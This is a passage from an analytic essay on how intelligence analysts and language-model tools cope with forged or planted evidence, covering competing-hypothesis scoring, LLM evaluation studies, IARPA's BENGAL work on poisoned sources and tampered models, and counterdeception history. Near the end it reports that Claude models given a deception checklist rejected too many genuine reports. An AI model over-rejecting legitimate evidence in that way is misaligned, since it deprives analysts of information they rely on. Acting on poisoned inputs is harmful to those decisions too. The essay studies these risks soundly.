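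It can also fail because it rejects explanations that conflict with the evidence, so a deceiver's most useful forgery is one that conflicts with the true explanation. Scott Roberts's *LLM SATs FTW* describes a tool in which a language model lists the hypotheses, writes evidence for and against each, and scores every pairing of hypothesis and evidence from −5 to +5. The tool adds up the scores, and an analyst reviews the table and makes the final decision.

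Suppose an attack is coming in the south. Four planted reports each score +3 for the north and −3 for the south, and a genuine photograph scores −5 for the north and +5 for the south. The total is 7 for the north and −7 for the south. If the analyst realises that the four reports have one author and counts them once, the total is −2 for the north and 2 for the south. If he counted all four separately but considered only the conflicts, he would still favour the north, because four reports conflict with a southern attack and only the photograph conflicts with a northern one.

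He could add a third hypothesis, that the attack is coming in the south and the enemy has planted reports pointing north. All five items fit it. But "the enemy planted it" can explain away almost any inconvenient report, so this hypothesis needs a prediction that could prove it wrong. He might predict that no bridging company will appear at the northern crossing by Thursday. If one did appear, that would count against the order being false, though the enemy might send a real company as a feint.

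Trials have not shown that the technique makes language models harder to deceive. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 cases in subjects such as finance, medicine and accident investigation, then asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those extracted from the experts' own documents, although another language model did the judging. Giving the models structured analytic techniques, including competing hypotheses, had mixed effects, depending on the model. The best models are therefore good at proposing explanations, but the test didn't measure how they handle forged evidence.

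Two other studies used intelligence problems. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 on three sets of reports used to train analysts. The models mostly summarised the reports and missed the hidden connections, even with software that organised the evidence for them. Those models are long out of date. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that lets analysts compare two competing judgements against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it through example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether the tool seems useful but not whether users would notice a planted document.

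### BENGAL

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies, described its plans for the BENGAL research programme in *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023). One of the four topics was how to work with "imperfect or poisoned sources". IARPA wanted methods to judge how reliable a source is, infer its intentions, measure how far other sources corroborate it, and extract reliable information from biased material.

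The plan has two 12-month phases, and the second depends on the results of the first. Teams propose their own tests, and an independent group checks the results. IARPA ruled out methods that need classified data, which makes it easier for universities to take part. But the researchers will have to simulate the records that matter most for the invented intercept, such as who knew that a radio link was insecure.

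IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) compares BENGAL's technology to an anti-virus scan that probes models for malicious code. The comparison suits a model that someone has tampered with better than it suits a planted report, because the model that reads the report may have nothing wrong with it.

The programme is running late. IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), a leaflet from that December, gave 2024 as the starting year, but the current programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, gives 2026. The five lead teams are from Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the testing. The page lists no results and does not show which team is working on poisoned sources. If the first phase began in 2026, it could not have finished before the end of that year.

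The page also no longer lists the original topic on bias and diverse perspectives, which was the closest to the problem of framing. But it now says that intelligence applications must work even when their inputs are poisoned or corrupted. That is a demanding goal, since a model might have to reach the right answer when most of the reports it finds come from the enemy.

### Who keeps the records

Someone has to maintain the records that the checklist calls for, especially records of an opponent's past deceptions. American agencies have twice built up specialist staff for this work and then let them go. Bruce is an advocate as well as a historian here, since he took part in both efforts and argues for a third.

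The first effort began under William Casey, who ran the CIA from 1981 to 1987 and had a strong interest in deception. The agency set up a unit of fewer than ten analysts in 1982 and began a seven-day course on deception in 1985. It broke up the unit soon after Casey died in 1987. When James Woolsey took over the agency in 1993, he learned that the course had been dropped for lack of interest, and he compared this to "a navy that does not teach its sailors how to swim."

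Woolsey restored the work, and it grew for several years after he left. A 1998 assessment covered several rival states' methods, and a graduate programme produced more than 750 specialists between 2002 and 2015. In most other respects the work declined again in the early 2000s, as agencies turned to terrorism and other urgent problems.

Bruce gives three reasons for the decline. Counterdeception, the work of detecting an opponent's deception and limiting its effect, did not fit neatly into any department. It also seemed less urgent than immediate threats. Finally, once most analysts accepted its importance, managers could say that every analyst was now a deception analyst and that specialists were unnecessary. Bruce also notes that the work makes analysts unpopular, because uncovering a successful deception exposes a colleague's mistake, as happened with Rabta.

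An agency could repeat the third mistake with language models by adding the deception checklist to every model's instructions and considering the job done. That would take little effort and might catch some careless forgeries. But a model can't compare a new report with an opponent's past methods unless someone has studied and recorded them, and it can't order a new photograph to settle a doubt unless someone has authorised it to. A small specialist unit could keep the records, write realistic test cases and investigate the reports that a model flags as suspicious. The unit would also need protection from managers who don't want to find out that their analysts were fooled.

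### Observers on the ground

Better records do not help if an opponent controls most of the sources. Krohley expects AI-generated falsehoods to overwhelm the online material that the U.S. military relies on to understand foreign populations. He recommends using AI to filter out false material but thinks this will not be enough. He also proposes that soldiers and academics report what they see and hear on the ground, in a consistent form that military AI systems can use.

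He also wants soldiers to interpret what they see. He thinks the military has treated them as sensors that collect facts for others to explain. A patrol that knows a town could report that a supposed riot was actually a wedding, which a model reading social media might miss.

Krohley offers an argument rather than trial results, and he runs a consultancy that specialises in this sort of analysis. But his logic is sound within limits, because an observer whom the enemy doesn't control provides evidence that forged documents cannot change.

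Observers can also be honestly mistaken, as General Cramer was, and they can't visit most enemy headquarters or see what a commander intends. Their reports go into the same archive as everything else, so a model may give one eyewitness report less weight than ten repetitions of a false story unless it can distinguish the eyewitness report from the repetitions.

### The cost of suspicion

All these methods encourage doubt, and too much doubt can be as harmful as too little. The CIA learned this under James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974. He and his staff believed in an all-embracing Soviet deception plan, and the agency spent years doubting Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector. Bruce writes that their exaggerated view of Soviet deception harmed the agency's operations. It also discredited the subject, so many officers in the 1980s resisted even modest efforts to study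 deception.

The checklist could lead to the same mistake, because in wartime the enemy has a motive to falsify almost any report worth reading, and often the opportunity. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst finds both motive and opportunity for 95 percent of planted reports and 60 percent of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.6, which raises the probability that a report is planted from 5 percent to about 8 percent. If he discarded every report that met both tests, he would lose about 48 of the 50 planted reports in every 1,000 and 570 of the 950 genuine ones, so most of the reports he flagged would be genuine, as with the deception detectors.

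Language models can also make this mistake, as the Claude models did with Pradhan and Goley's checklist. An agency that gives its model the deception checklist should therefore count how many genuine reports, including surprising ones, the model then rejects.

The checklist is better used to decide what to check next. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer warns that sources with poor records sometimes supply critical information, which analysts can miss if they judge a report by its source alone. Directive 203 likewise tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who doubts the order to the 4th Brigade can still report it with low confidence and note that the enemy may know the link is insecure. The commander can then have a drone check the northern crossing before sending a division there.
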